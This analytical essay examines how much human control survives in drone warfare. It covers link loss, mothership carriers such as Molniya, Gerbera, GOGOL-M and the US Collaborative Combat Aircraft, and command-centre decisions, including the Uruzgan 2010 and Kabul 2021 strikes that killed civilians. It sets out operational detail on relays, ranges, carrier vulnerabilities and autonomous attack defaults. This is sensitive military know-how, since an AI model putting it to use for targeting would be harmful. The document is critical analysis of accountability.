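Whoever was responsible, somebody outside the Ukrainian chain of command changed how much control Ukrainian operators had over armed drones in flight. If such a drone attacks unless a person objects, a 20-second interruption means that nobody can stop an attack during that time, though no Ukrainian commander chose to give up that control. What the drone does in the gap depends on its programming for a lost link. Commanders expect an enemy to jam their links, but a supplier's speed limit can affect every drone on the service in the same night, however many spare relays each unit has.

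### What the link cannot supply

Good links provide part of what control requires. They give the operator a picture, which is most of the information she will get about the scene. A relay high above the target lets her keep that picture and the ability to abort further into the dive, which gives her seconds to change her mind. Delay takes up little of that time on most modern links. If the drone is ten seconds from impact, Starlink uses about a sixth of a second and the slowest path in the table about two seconds. She can use the remaining time only if she is looking at the screen.

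Carey argues that control by approval assumes a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. His case that all three assumptions no longer hold is strongest for the jammed belt along the front and weaker elsewhere. The drones in the Kyiv strikes flew through some of the most heavily jammed airspace in the world, and Russia paid for mesh radios that can cost more than $8,000 each so that a pilot could steer by hand. Armies evidently still pay for a human pilot when they think one will hit more targets.

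But those strikes do little to recommend human control. According to the published account, the pilot who flew into the business centre had a live picture, time to correct the course and a link that lasted. He could presumably have turned away, but no relay could have given him a reason to. Nor can a relay make an operator look at the right screen, recognise an ambulance or doubt what the software has marked. Better links may even reduce the attention each picture gets, because once several clear pictures arrive in one room, it is tempting to give them all to the same person.

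## What a mothership does and where the human sits

A mothership carries attack drones to the target area and sometimes also circles above the target as a relay. The term "mothership" refers only to the transport role, so determining who chose a drone's target requires knowing what else the mothership was doing.

### Four functions under one name

A mothership can carry drones, relay their signals, run computations for them and host the person who commands them. Few do all four, and only some of these functions give a person more control over an attack.

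Carrying an FPV drone to the target area adds only range, by saving its short-lived battery for the search and the dive. It does not improve the pilot's radio link, and she may lose control if the carrier takes the drone beyond the reach of her signal. The mission then requires another link or a drone that needs no pilot.

Relaying can add to human control, because a carrier above the target keeps the pilot connected further into the dive. How much it adds depends on what link the drone would have without it. Forty kilometres behind the front, a drone with no relay might have no pilot at all. Five kilometres from the pilot's trench, it would probably have a direct link anyway, and the relay mostly gives the enemy one more thing to shoot at.

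A mothership's onboard computer can strengthen or weaken human control. A mothership has room for bigger processors and better cameras than a drone that will blow itself up. Its software might give the pilot better information by combining the drones' pictures into one map or marking likely vehicles for her to check. During the same flight, it might also assign each drone a target, in which case the software makes the engagement decision unless she approves every assignment.

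In hosting, the commander is aboard the larger aircraft, as when a fighter pilot directs uncrewed jets flying nearby. Her link to them is short, so it is harder to jam, and she may see the target with her own sensors. But she also has to fly her own aircraft and stay alive. If she has given the drones broad permission to attack, being close to them adds little to her control.

### Carriers that relay FPV drones

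Both armies in Ukraine fly small carrier drones that also relay signals. A crew launches the carrier with one or more FPV drones attached, and it flies to the target area and releases one. The FPV drone sends its picture to the carrier, which passes it to a pilot at a ground station tens of kilometres away, and her commands return by the same route. She searches for a target, and she and the commander beside her decide whether to attack it, as they would with an ordinary FPV drone. She then steers the drone into the target. If she sends no commands and the drone has no targeting software, it misses or crashes.

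Ukraine seems to have been the first to use motherships. Russian troops first encountered them in November 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv, we have a problem*. By the spring of 2025 Ukraine had shown carriers for one, two, four and six FPV drones, and Euromaidan Press reports that the six-drone model also worked as a repeater.

Russia's first use of motherships is harder to date. In September 2024 the Russian military blogger Yuri Podolyaka quoted Ukrainian soldiers who said that a reusable carrier had brought FPV drones 40 kilometres behind the front, found targets for them and relayed their signals. An opinion piece in the EurAsian Times repeated the story but found no hard evidence for it. The first confirmed sighting came in June 2025, when a camera recorded a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, carrying an FPV quadcopter.

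It is less certain that this Molniya relayed anything, because a photograph of one drone under another shows only that the larger one carries the smaller. Euromaidan Press thought it could act as a relay, but Beskrestnov said it had no repeater and only carried the smaller drone on the way to its own target. Militarnyi's *FPV Drone on Mobile Communication* describes how such a pair can work without a repeater. The Molniya drops its FPV drones 5 to 10 kilometres from the target, in an area with good 4G coverage, and their operators take control over the phone network. The two descriptions may fit different batches.

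The Gerbera, a cheap drone used alongside the Shahed, is better evidence of a carrier built to relay signals. On 3 February 2026 Beskrestnov published photographs of a downed Gerbera with a bracket for an FPV drone and a repeater. Another was found two days later with the FPV drone still attached, and on 9 February a video showed a mid-air launch, according to UNIAN's *Нова тактика*, which retells a Forbes article. Some Gerberas also carry mesh radios, which can relay the signal the rest of the way back to the operator.

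Russia routinely uses motherships near the front, but evidence for long-range use is thin. The Institute for the Study of War reports growing use of Orlan and Molniya motherships against supply routes since at least August 2025, and the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian think tank, describes the tactic on several sectors of the front. The long-range evidence is consistent with an experiment that mostly fails. In September 2026, Pitsuriak's *Flash* reported Beskrestnov's view that Shaheds and Gerberas had been carrying FPV drones for more than a year, but only once every week or two, because the small drones tend to lose contact and fall. The same month, 24 Канал's *Росіяни запустили нову схему атак* (2026) found no reliable confirmation that Shahed carriers were an established tactic.

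A carrier may be able to fly farther than it can relay a pilot's signals. A Russian company has marketed a carrier called the Admiral since 2023, for transporting two FPV drones up to 400 kilometres. It cruises at 120 kilometres an hour for four hours, a total of 480 kilometres, so it could not return from 400 kilometres away. It also could not keep a pilot in the loop at that distance by itself, because from a height of 1,000 metres the curve of the earth limits its direct link with a 10-metre mast to about 140 kilometres. Beyond that range, operators need a satellite, a phone network or more relays, or they have to let the drones attack autonomously.

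A relaying carrier can also give the people in charge more information. TWZ suggested that one could watch from above and spot targets while its FPV drones attacked. Because its camera stays overhead, it may show the commander something the pilot cannot see, such as a bus coming round a bend. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer interviewed in TASS's *Use of Gerbera drone carrier to ensure operations deep behind Ukrainian lines*, points out that a pilot who misses can launch the next drone. The pilot can also hold it back while she finds out what the first one hit.

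Kuzyakin also gave TASS reasons why carriers had not become widespread. An FPV drone normally needs two radio channels, one for control and one for video. With a carrier in between, it needs two to the carrier and two more from the carrier to the ground, and the carrier needs several for itself. He called this growth exponential, but by his own count it is linear, at four channels for each FPV drone in the air, so two drones need eight plus the carrier's own. Interference on any of these channels can spoil an attack. The commander of Ukraine's Typhoon drone unit described the same difficulty to Forbes, saying that with analogue video every drone has to use a different frequency.

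### What happens when the carrier goes down

The other difficulty is that all the drones depend on one aircraft. If any aircraft, large or small, has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the target area, then on average 4.8 out of six FPV drones arrive, whether they fly separately or share a carrier. But if they fly separately and their chances are independent, all six fail to arrive only about once in 15,600 attempts, compared with once in five on a single carrier.

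The carrier is an easier target than an FPV drone, which Kuzyakin considers almost impossible to intercept. He says the carrier flies more slowly and shows up clearly on radar. According to the Typhoon commander, carriers with rotors fly at only 300 to 400 metres, where rifles, other drones and jammers can all reach them.

The effect of losing a mothership on human control depends on when the enemy shoots it down. If the FPV drones are still attached, they go down too and can't attack anyone. Geekweek Interia's *Ukraińcy dopadli "statek-matkę". Przenosiła dwa dodatkowe drony* reports that Ukrainian operators shot down a Molniya with two FPV drones on board in October 2026.

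If a mothership stops relaying signals after it has released its drones, while pilots are still searching for targets, the pilots lose video from every drone that relies on it and cannot send commands. Drones without targeting software then fail harmlessly, or at least come down at random. If a pilot has already locked a drone's software on to a vehicle, the drone may finish the attack, and the pilot can no longer call it off.

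The Typhoon commander called a lock-on function the most promising next step for carrier drones. StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) concludes that the artificial intelligence advertised on the Russian aircraft is a video tracker, which is similar software. Lock-on is attractive because it reduces the drone's reliance on the carrier in the last seconds, which it does by reducing the pilot's role.

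### GOGOL-M: a carrier whose drones need no pilot

Ukraine's GOGOL-M is a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of about six metres that carries two FPV drones under its wings. Strategy Force Solutions, a Ukrainian start-up, makes it. The company's chief technology officer, identified by his first name, Andrii, described the drone to Forbes in May 2025.

The carrier runs the full version of the company's autopilot, SmartPilot, and each FPV drone runs a lighter one. SmartPilot navigates without satellite signals by comparing what its cameras see with stored satellite images and predicting where it should be. dev.ua's *Ukraine first used an AI-powered drone to strike Russian targets* describes a mission in which the carrier flies to the target area, releases both drones and turns for home. The drones then search for their targets and attack them, or land and wait in ambush, for example beside a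 road that a convoy is due to use.

Published ranges for the system differ:

- Rozouvan (2025), in *Ukraine's Strategy Force Solution develops ‘mother ship UAV' with 300 km range*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, reports that the carrier travels about 300 kilometres and the FPV drones then fly another 10 to 20. This came from a company representative.
- In the company's account to Forbes, as Litnarovych and Frolova, in *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes*, retell it, the targets are up to 300 kilometres away.
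- Army Technology has the carrier deploying the drones "to a distance of 300 kilometres (km) from an enemy target", but adds that the Ukrainian government confirmed only 100 kilometres one way, after which the carrier goes home.

Read literally, Army Technology's first figure would leave the FPV drones about 280 kilometres short, so it is probably a mistake. Militarnyi's *Attacking Enemy With FPV Drones* gives the version that best fits the rest. It cites Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for defence companies, which gives a maximum of 300 kilometres and says that the carrier returns for reuse on missions of up to 100 kilometres. The 300-kilometre figure is presumably for one-way missions.

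Janes lists the carrier's flight time as ten hours, which is odd because that is enough to fly 300 kilometres and back at only 60 kilometres an hour. The carrier may fly for that long only without its load. The advertised price of $10,000 for a mission with two drones also makes more sense if the carrier survives.

Nobody outside Ukraine's government and the company seems to have checked the combat claims. Andrii said he could not yet share verifiable footage of attacks, according to Espreso's *Ukrainian military debuts AI-powered GOGOL-M drones against Russian targets* (2025), and Litnarovych and Frolova describe the strikes as not independently verified. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced the system's use in combat and published a video, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered 'mother drone' for first time*. But Brave1 had supported the project,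 so his announcement can't be treated as independent confirmation.

Sources disagree about what the drones' laser does. According to several retellings of the Forbes interview, it is a scanner that maps the surroundings in three dimensions and works in any light or weather. Rozouvan describes it as only a rangefinder and, citing a post by Fedorov, says the cameras are the main sensor. If Rozouvan is right, the drones will probably find it harder to recognise a target in fog than the all-weather claim suggests.

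Broader assessments also give reason for doubt. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that such systems may fly without direct human control but typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. In August 2025, three months after the GOGOL-M announcement, the Snake Island Institute still judged both sides' systems to be mainly operator-driven. Both judgements concern what is typical, so an unusual prototype could be an exception.

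If the maker's account is right, people make their decisions before launch. According to Rozouvan, they set the target, route, altitude and method of attack, and provide pictures of the target. One of the soldiers who tested the system said, "I just set the waypoints, choose the targets, and watch it work."

The phrase "choose the targets" covers different degrees of human choice, depending on the mission. If the operator loads a picture of one bomber parked at a particular spot on an airfield, he has chosen a specific object, and the software has to find it. In an ambush, the convoy has not yet arrived when he makes his choice, so he can only describe the kind of target he wants attacked. Some hours later, the drone selects particular lorries that fit the description.

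Another tester watched from a coordination centre, so the centre evidently receives some kind of picture at least some of the time. It is unclear whether anyone there can call off an attack, which would put them on the loop while the link lasts. Otherwise they are out of the loop. In either case, the attack goes ahead when nobody answers.

This appeals to the army because the drones no longer need the GOGOL-M once it has released them, so shooting it down at that point would not stop them. An FPV drone flown through a carrier depends on its pilot's commands, so she can stop it, but it also fails when the carrier does. Even if the company has exaggerated its results, the design shows that a mothership can deliver weapons that need no operator. Such a mothership would extend the reach of an attack by 300 kilometres without extending human control.

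### The fighter pilot and the uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force wants people in cockpits to remain in charge of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry some of their missiles. The crewed fighter is a mothership only in a loose sense, because it carries the person who directs the jets but not the jets themselves.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program has two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. DVIDS's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026), an Air Force release from February, announced flights with inert weapons and said that throughout testing a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions".

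The first live shot followed in July, when a Fury fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026), Anduril's Lattice software searched for the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course. A human supervisor then gave the order to fire, and the computer released the missile. This was human-in-the-loop control, since a person made the decision to engage and software did nearly everything else.

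The supervisor was on the ground, not in a fighter. Anduril described the shot as "beyond-line-of-sight", so the order presumably reached the aircraft through a satellite or some other relay. The test showed a distant person commanding an armed jet over a long link, which is roughly how Reaper crews work, though they also fly the aircraft. It did not show how much a pilot can supervise while flying her own aircraft. Because the target was simulated, the test could also show little about identification, such as the risk of mistaking an airliner for an enemy.

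Officials firmly say that a human authorises weapon release, but their statements leave unclear what the aircraft may do autonomously. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) says that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the next paragraph, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says that the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

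The two statements agree if the parameters only concern how to make a shot that a person has already ordered, as they did in the July test. But a pilot could also set parameters that tell two wingmen to attack, for the next ten minutes, anything in a certain block of sky that fails to identify itself as friendly. General White's statement would allow this, but the release's own promise would rule it out. Whether pilots may give such an order will depend on which statement the eventual operating manual follows.

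The commitment to have a human give the order to fire comes from this programme, and a later government could relax it without breaking a general ban. New Atlas overstates the rule when it attributes the human fire order to standard American protocol that forbids autonomous weapon release, because Directive 3000.09 provides for approving weapons that select their own targets.

The second design, the Vengeance, fired its first missile in November 2026, launching an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that a bay helps the aircraft avoid radar and notes that the Air Force has already ordered both types into production. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, published on 2 December, reports that both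 types are due to join the Air Force's existing aircraft in the exercise Emerald Flag that month. The exercise should test the arrangement better than either missile shot did, if the Air Force publishes what the pilots were asked to do.

The July release also says that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This is a clear rule about authority, but it is optimistic to expect the radio link to hold throughout a war with a capable enemy. If the Air Force keeps its word, a wingman that loses contact will not fire. Shooting down the fighter would therefore also stop its wingmen from firing, unless somebody on the ground or in another cockpit could take over. An enemy would learn this quickly, and the Air Force would then have a strong military reason to loosen the promise, most likely when it had the least chance to think the change through.

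### Jiu Tian, drone boats and Operation Spiderweb

China's Jiu Tian is by far the biggest flying carrier. Its state-owned manufacturer, AVIC, first flew it in December 2025. BGR's *China's First 'Flying Aircraft Carrier' Just Completed Its Test Flight* reports a 25-metre wingspan, a 16-tonne take-off weight, a six-tonne payload and room for 100 drones. With the payload split evenly among them, each drone could weigh 60 kilograms, a third as much as a Shahed.

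El Español's *Así es 'Jiutian', la nave nodriza autónoma de China* (2026) calls the Jiu Tian a flying command centre, which would mean it does computing for its drones as well as carrying them. So far this is mostly a prediction. The aircraft has flown, but VPK.name's *Несёт сотню дронов* describes it at work only in a computer rendering. The Jiu Tian is also supposed to serve as an emergency communications repeater after disasters, and a repeater could also relay drone video.

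It is unclear who would approve the attacks. A hundred high-definition video streams at 25 megabits a second each would need 2.5 gigabits a second, far more than this kind of link normally carries, and somebody would have to watch them. A force that releases a hundred drones together will probably rely on software to monitor most of the video, regardless of what it says about who approves attacks.

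Ukraine's drone boats are more modest and have seen much combat. Their first FPV attack, in December 2024, hit a Russian-occupied oil platform in the Black Sea. Four months later, boats off Crimea launched FPV drones that destroyed two air-defence vehicles. According to Russian accounts cited in Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike drones from everything including Black Sea robo boats* (2026), the Sea Baby boat can now carry six to eight FPV drones in side compartments. Ukraine's security service, which operates the Sea Baby, assumes a range of 1,500 kilometres. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Now Has a Drone Boat That Launches Bomber Drones* reports that other boats have launched heavier bomber drones, one of them against a radar in Crimea.

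Crews ashore steer these boats by satellite, according to Euromaidan Press. The obvious way to fly the FPV drones is through the boat's satellite terminal, though published accounts are vague about this. The boat's antenna is barely above the waves, so it is a poor relay for a drone that dives behind a building. The boat also depends on whoever runs the satellites.

Ukrainian crews send several boats in case one is lost. The Public's *For the first time, the Ukrainian Armed Forces have struck Russian forces* relays a marine brigade's account of a July 2026 raid in which Russian forces used four Lancet loitering munitions to destroy one Barracuda boat. The others reached the launch point, and their FPV drones took off after further reconnaissance. If the account is accurate, this reconnaissance suggests that people were still choosing targets after the boats arrived.

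Some boats launch interceptors instead. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that an interceptor launched from a boat had brought down a Shahed for the first time, according to Realitatea's *Ucraina transformă bărcile, avioanele și roboții în lansatoare de drone*. A mistaken interception is much less likely to kill anybody, so there is less reason to wait for a person's approval.

Ukraine used lorries as the carriers in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Michigan Public's *The many ways Ukraine carries out unprecedented drone attacks* (2025) describes small drones hidden inside them. Help Net Security reported that specially modified trailers brought the drones within reach of the airfields and that mobile phone networks linked the drones to their pilots. Euromaidan Press credits the drones with destroying more than a dozen warplanes.

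This operation used almost entirely separate systems to carry the drones and to relay their signals. Lorries drove the drones to the target, and Russia's own phone masts supplied the connection. Once the drones were in the air, the Ukrainians could lose every trailer and still continue the attack, but they needed the phone network unless software on board could finish the job. It is uncertain how much the drones could do alone, or what each would have done if it had lost contact with its pilot.

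The table sets the cases side by side. "Silence" means that the person gives no answer or that the answer does not arrive.

| Case | Functions performed | Place of the human | Default on silence | Single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya without a repeater | Carries | Pilot at a ground station | Attack fails, unless the drone has locked on | Carrier until release, then the phone network |
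| Gerbera or Ukrainian carrier with a repeater | Carries and relays | Pilot at a distant ground station | Attack fails, unless the drone has locked on | Carrier, throughout the attack |
| GOGOL-M (maker's account) | Carries; computes for its own flight, while the FPV drones carry their own software | Planner before launch; perhaps an observer afterwards | Attack goes ahead | Carrier until release; after that, only faults in the shared software |
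| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Fighter hosts the commander; it does not carry the jets | Supervisor on the ground in the July 2026 test; fighter cockpit in the plan | No weapon release, by stated policy | Link to the person, or the fighter she sits in |
| Jiu Tian | Carries; may also relay and compute | Unclear | Unclear | Carrier until release, and longer if it relays |
| Ukrainian drone boats | Carry; probably relay | Crews ashore | Probably the attack fails | Each boat for its own drones; the satellite service for all |
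| Operation Spiderweb | Lorries carry | Remote pilots | Uncertain | Each trailer until launch, then the phone network |

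## How a command centre makes a remote strike decision

An FPV pilot may have only her commander beside her when she decides to attack, while people on as many as three continents can watch the crew of a large American drone at work. The usual example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft that carries missiles and bombs and can circle for most of a day.

### Who watches and who decides

Two crews fly each Reaper mission. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, a crew at an airfield near the fighting handles take-off and landing, and a second crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission over a long-distance link. The local crew use a direct radio because the delay on a satellite link would make landing dangerous. The Air Force says it divides the work this way to send fewer people abroad and to control many flights from one place.

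The remote crew consists of a pilot, a sensor operator who aims the camera, and an intelligence coordinator who handles written messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), analysts at other bases watch the same video, and an air controller with the troops radios the crew on behalf of the ground commander. In theory, anyone on the Air Force's intelligence network can open any picture on it from anywhere, according to an extract from Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain* in HuffPost.

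All this takes a lot of people. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that the Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in the air for 24 hours. An F-16 fighter, with a pilot on board, needed fewer than 100 per mission.

Only a few of these people can approve an attack, and who they are depends on the kind of attack. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory on his site Geographical Imaginations, describes how this worked in Afghanistan in 2010. A commander whose troops faced an imminent threat could approve a strike himself, but an attack on a listed "high-value individual" needed extra clearance through the air operations centre in Qatar.

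| Person | Can approve an attack? | Can stop one? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander with the troops | Yes, against an imminent threat to them | Yes |
| Air operations centre in Qatar | Its clearance is necessary for listed individuals | Yes, by withholding that clearance |
| Headquarters above the commander | Not needed for an imminent threat | Yes, if it finds out in time |
| Air controller beside the commander | No; he passes on the commander's approval | He can refuse to pass on an order that breaks the rules |
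| Pilot of the aircraft that fires | No, though he is formally responsible for the attack | He can hold fire |
| Sensor operator and intelligence coordinator | No | Only by speaking up |
| Video analysts | No | Only by sending a message that somebody heeds |
| Legal adviser | No | Only by persuading a commander |

More people can stop an attack than can approve one, but someone with doubts can turn to them only if she knows that an attack is coming and can reach one who will listen.

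### Ukrainian command posts

Ukrainian command posts also have walls of screens, but they have much less time to decide on a strike. An FPV drone flying at 110 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres, the upper end of its normal range, in about eight minutes, which is too little time to consult a lawyer in another city.

By 2025 the Ukrainian military was increasingly requiring all drones and reconnaissance systems to feed data into shared software, according to CSIS interviews with officers and manufacturers. The best-known example of this software is Delta, the defence ministry's battle-management system, which shows friendly and enemy positions on one digital map. Its sources include American Skydio drones; Zvook, a system that detects aircraft by sound; and Griselda, a program that extracts intelligence from chat groups and intercepted messages.

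An officer at a command post can watch a road through a reconnaissance drone, check the map for Ukrainian units nearby, and tell an FPV crew by radio or chat to attack a vehicle. As the FPV drone flies in, its pilot sees the target from the front and the officer sees it from above. Two views are better than one shared picture because a tree that hides a person from one camera may not hide him from the other. But the officer usually cannot abort the attack himself. He has to tell the pilot, who then has to react in the seconds that remain.

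The crew holds much of the authority. The commander who decides whether to attack may be in the same dugout as the pilot. His freedom to decide without asking the post above him probably depends on the brigade and the target. If his orders are to stop all traffic on a stretch of enemy road, he in effect has advance approval and only has to judge whether a vehicle is enemy traffic. If the post sends him to one particular lorry, the officer at the screens has made most of the decision.

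CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop, with people making the engagement decisions. But it also says operators can override the autonomous functions, which sounds more like human-on-the-loop supervision. Both descriptions fit a pilot who picks the target and then lets software steer the dive.

The same software has cut training for drones with autonomous features to between 30 minutes and a day. A crew can learn to lock on to a vehicle in that time, but can hardly learn which vehicles it should not attack. Less experienced crews depend more on the people at the command post to recognise mistakes.

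### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Two American investigations show how a command chain can fail even when its video link works. The first concerns an attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Helicopters fired the missiles, but most of the commander's information about the target came from a Predator drone.

American special forces and Afghan troops had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles driving towards the village, and when the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator crew in Nevada took over. The official investigation found that the Predator crew tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) gives almost four hours, and the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts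 of U.S. drone attack* (2011) gives more than four for all the American observers together.

The three vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. According to Holder, they were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had often persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. At 8.46 a.m. two helicopters destroyed all three. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Village elders named 23 dead, while military investigators identified 15 or 16.

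The ground commander believed the vehicles held insurgents who were circling to reinforce the fighters near Khod. The Predator crew believed it too, and were eager for a strike. When the travellers got out to pray at dawn, as any devout Muslims might, the crew took it as further evidence that they were Taliban.

Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida were less certain. Their leader, a civilian contractor, had no direct line to the ground commander. She sent chat messages to the Predator crew, and the pilot decided what to pass on by radio. Gregory used the investigation file to trace what happened to her team's most important observation.

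At 5.36 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator did not believe it. The pilot told the air controller that there were two "possible" children. About two hours later the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, and the crew answered "early teens" without checking with the analysts in Florida. The analysts then confirmed the age but reduced the count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. A seven-year-old could be taken for a possible fighter without anyone lying, because the lead analyst and the controller understood "adolescent" differently. The Los Angeles Times reports that the lead analyst had used the word for people who looked 7 to 13, whereas the controller told investigators that he took it to mean someone about 15.

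At 7.10 a.m. the analysts also saw that the vehicles had turned west and seemed to be leaving. Their leader wrote that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The intelligence coordinator in Nevada dismissed her assessment, and the crew never passed it to the controller.

Officers at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar had the same video on a giant screen. The captain on night duty had been in the job for three weeks, his senior officers were asleep, and nobody made an entry in the mission log for two hours. Soon after 8 a.m., the day shift's legal adviser, Captain Brad Cowan, asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a colleague measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that the grounds for an airstrike were insufficient. He had seen no hostile act or intent, and he was worried that children were probably present. His commanding officer decided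 to send different helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

The ground commander did not know about this plan when he ordered the attack. He later insisted that he had told Kandahar between 8.20 and 8.30 that he intended to attack, but the transcripts of his reports that investigators received end at 6.50. The day-shift captain said that headquarters staff would have stopped him if they had known.

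The drone's data link worked, but communication between the people involved was very poor. For staff in Kandahar to reach the ground commander, someone had to type a message to the Predator crew in Nevada, the pilot had to radio the controller in Afghanistan, and the commander then had to switch on a satellite phone.

Even people with the same picture disagreed about basic facts. Colonel Gus Benton, one level above Kandahar, pressed for a strike because he thought the vehicles were still approaching Khod, although an icon in the corner of the video showed that they were heading south-west. Estimates of how long they would take to reach the troops ranged from 15 minutes (the ground commander) to about three hours (one of the helicopter pilots).

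Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had ignored or played down evidence that the vehicles were harmless. He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the situation. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. The *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) also attributed the failures to both ground and air units.

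McHale found no breach of the laws of war or of the rules of engagement. Holder thinks the rules themselves were the problem. He argues that because they permitted an attack on people who showed hostile intent, the crew looked for weapons, men of fighting age and tactical movement, and never seriously considered that they might be watching ordinary travellers. He makes a good case about the crew, but Cowan applied the same rules and advised against the strike (though he later told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat). The rules might have prevented the strike if his advice had reached the man who ordered it.

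### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike came during the American evacuation, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and scores of Afghans at the airport. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike cell in Qatar mistook Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a threat and followed his car around the city. The Intercept (2021) reports that the surveillance lasted eight hours. The operators believed they were attacking a car carrying Islamic State fighters and explosives, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

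The missile killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns to protect civilians, lists their names and ages. Three of Ahmadi's children were among the dead, and the youngest victim was two.

Nobody on the strike team seems to have argued against the target beforehand. That September, CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

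Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led an inquiry that interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law or criminal negligence. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him attributing the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to fit new evidence to what one already believes. Said's team also found that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch. He told reporters that the operators "100% did not pick up on the child", according to CBS News. He defended them by saying that he had weeks to review what they had to absorb in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

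Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one he considered "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the narrowness of his findings. The Uruzgan case supports that criticism, because eleven years before the Kabul strike, people had watched civilians for hours and become more certain that they were fighters.

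Hours of watching did not correct the error, and a simple calculation shows how they can make it worse. Suppose the odds that a driver is an insurgent are 1 to 20. The watchers then see him do ten ordinary things, such as stopping to pray or loading his car, which an insurgent and an innocent man are equally likely to do. The odds should stay at 1 to 20, because the watchers have learned nothing about whether he is an insurgent. If they instead treat each act as one and a half times as likely from an insurgent, the ten acts multiply the odds by about 58, to nearly 3 to 1 that he is one, and the watchers feel that they have built a case.

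### How shared screens divide responsibility

Adding more watchers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If five people each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a child, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will notice the child about 99 per cent of the time. The chance is lower if they are all looking at the same blurred video and have all heard that it shows insurgents, because they then tend to miss the same things.

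Sharing the picture also lets each person leave the hardest question to someone else. In Uruzgan, the Predator pilot wondered aloud how children would affect the rules, but said he was "not worried from our standpoint so much", because that decision belonged to the ground commander. The ground commander could not see the vehicles and relied on the pilot to tell him who was in them. The lead analyst said afterwards that it was not her job to second-guess commanders, and the night captain in Kandahar told investigators that he had "just monitored".

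The helicopter crews joined last and had the least information. They had heard that troops were in contact with the enemy, but the ground commander had only requested aircraft as a precaution. Yet the crews were the only people who halted the attack that morning. According to the Los Angeles Times, they had already hit the vehicles when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children, and ceased fire.

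The Uruzgan chain had much of what the five conditions for control require, but it was split among different people. The ground commander had the authority to attack, hours to think and a radio to call off the helicopters. The analysts had the information he lacked. Cowan had a sound objection but nobody to give it to in time. Such an organisation can truthfully claim that people with good information, enough time and proper authority took part in the decision, even though none of them had all three.

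### The moral crumple zone

When a system like this fails, the person closest to the failure is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

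Uruzgan only partly fits this description. The Predator crew received the harshest criticism, and they worked within a system that gave them poor pictures and let them filter the analysts' messages. But the pilot could have passed on the warning that the vehicles were leaving, and the system did not force him to withhold it. The crew were also not the only ones blamed, since McChrystal reprimanded senior officers too.

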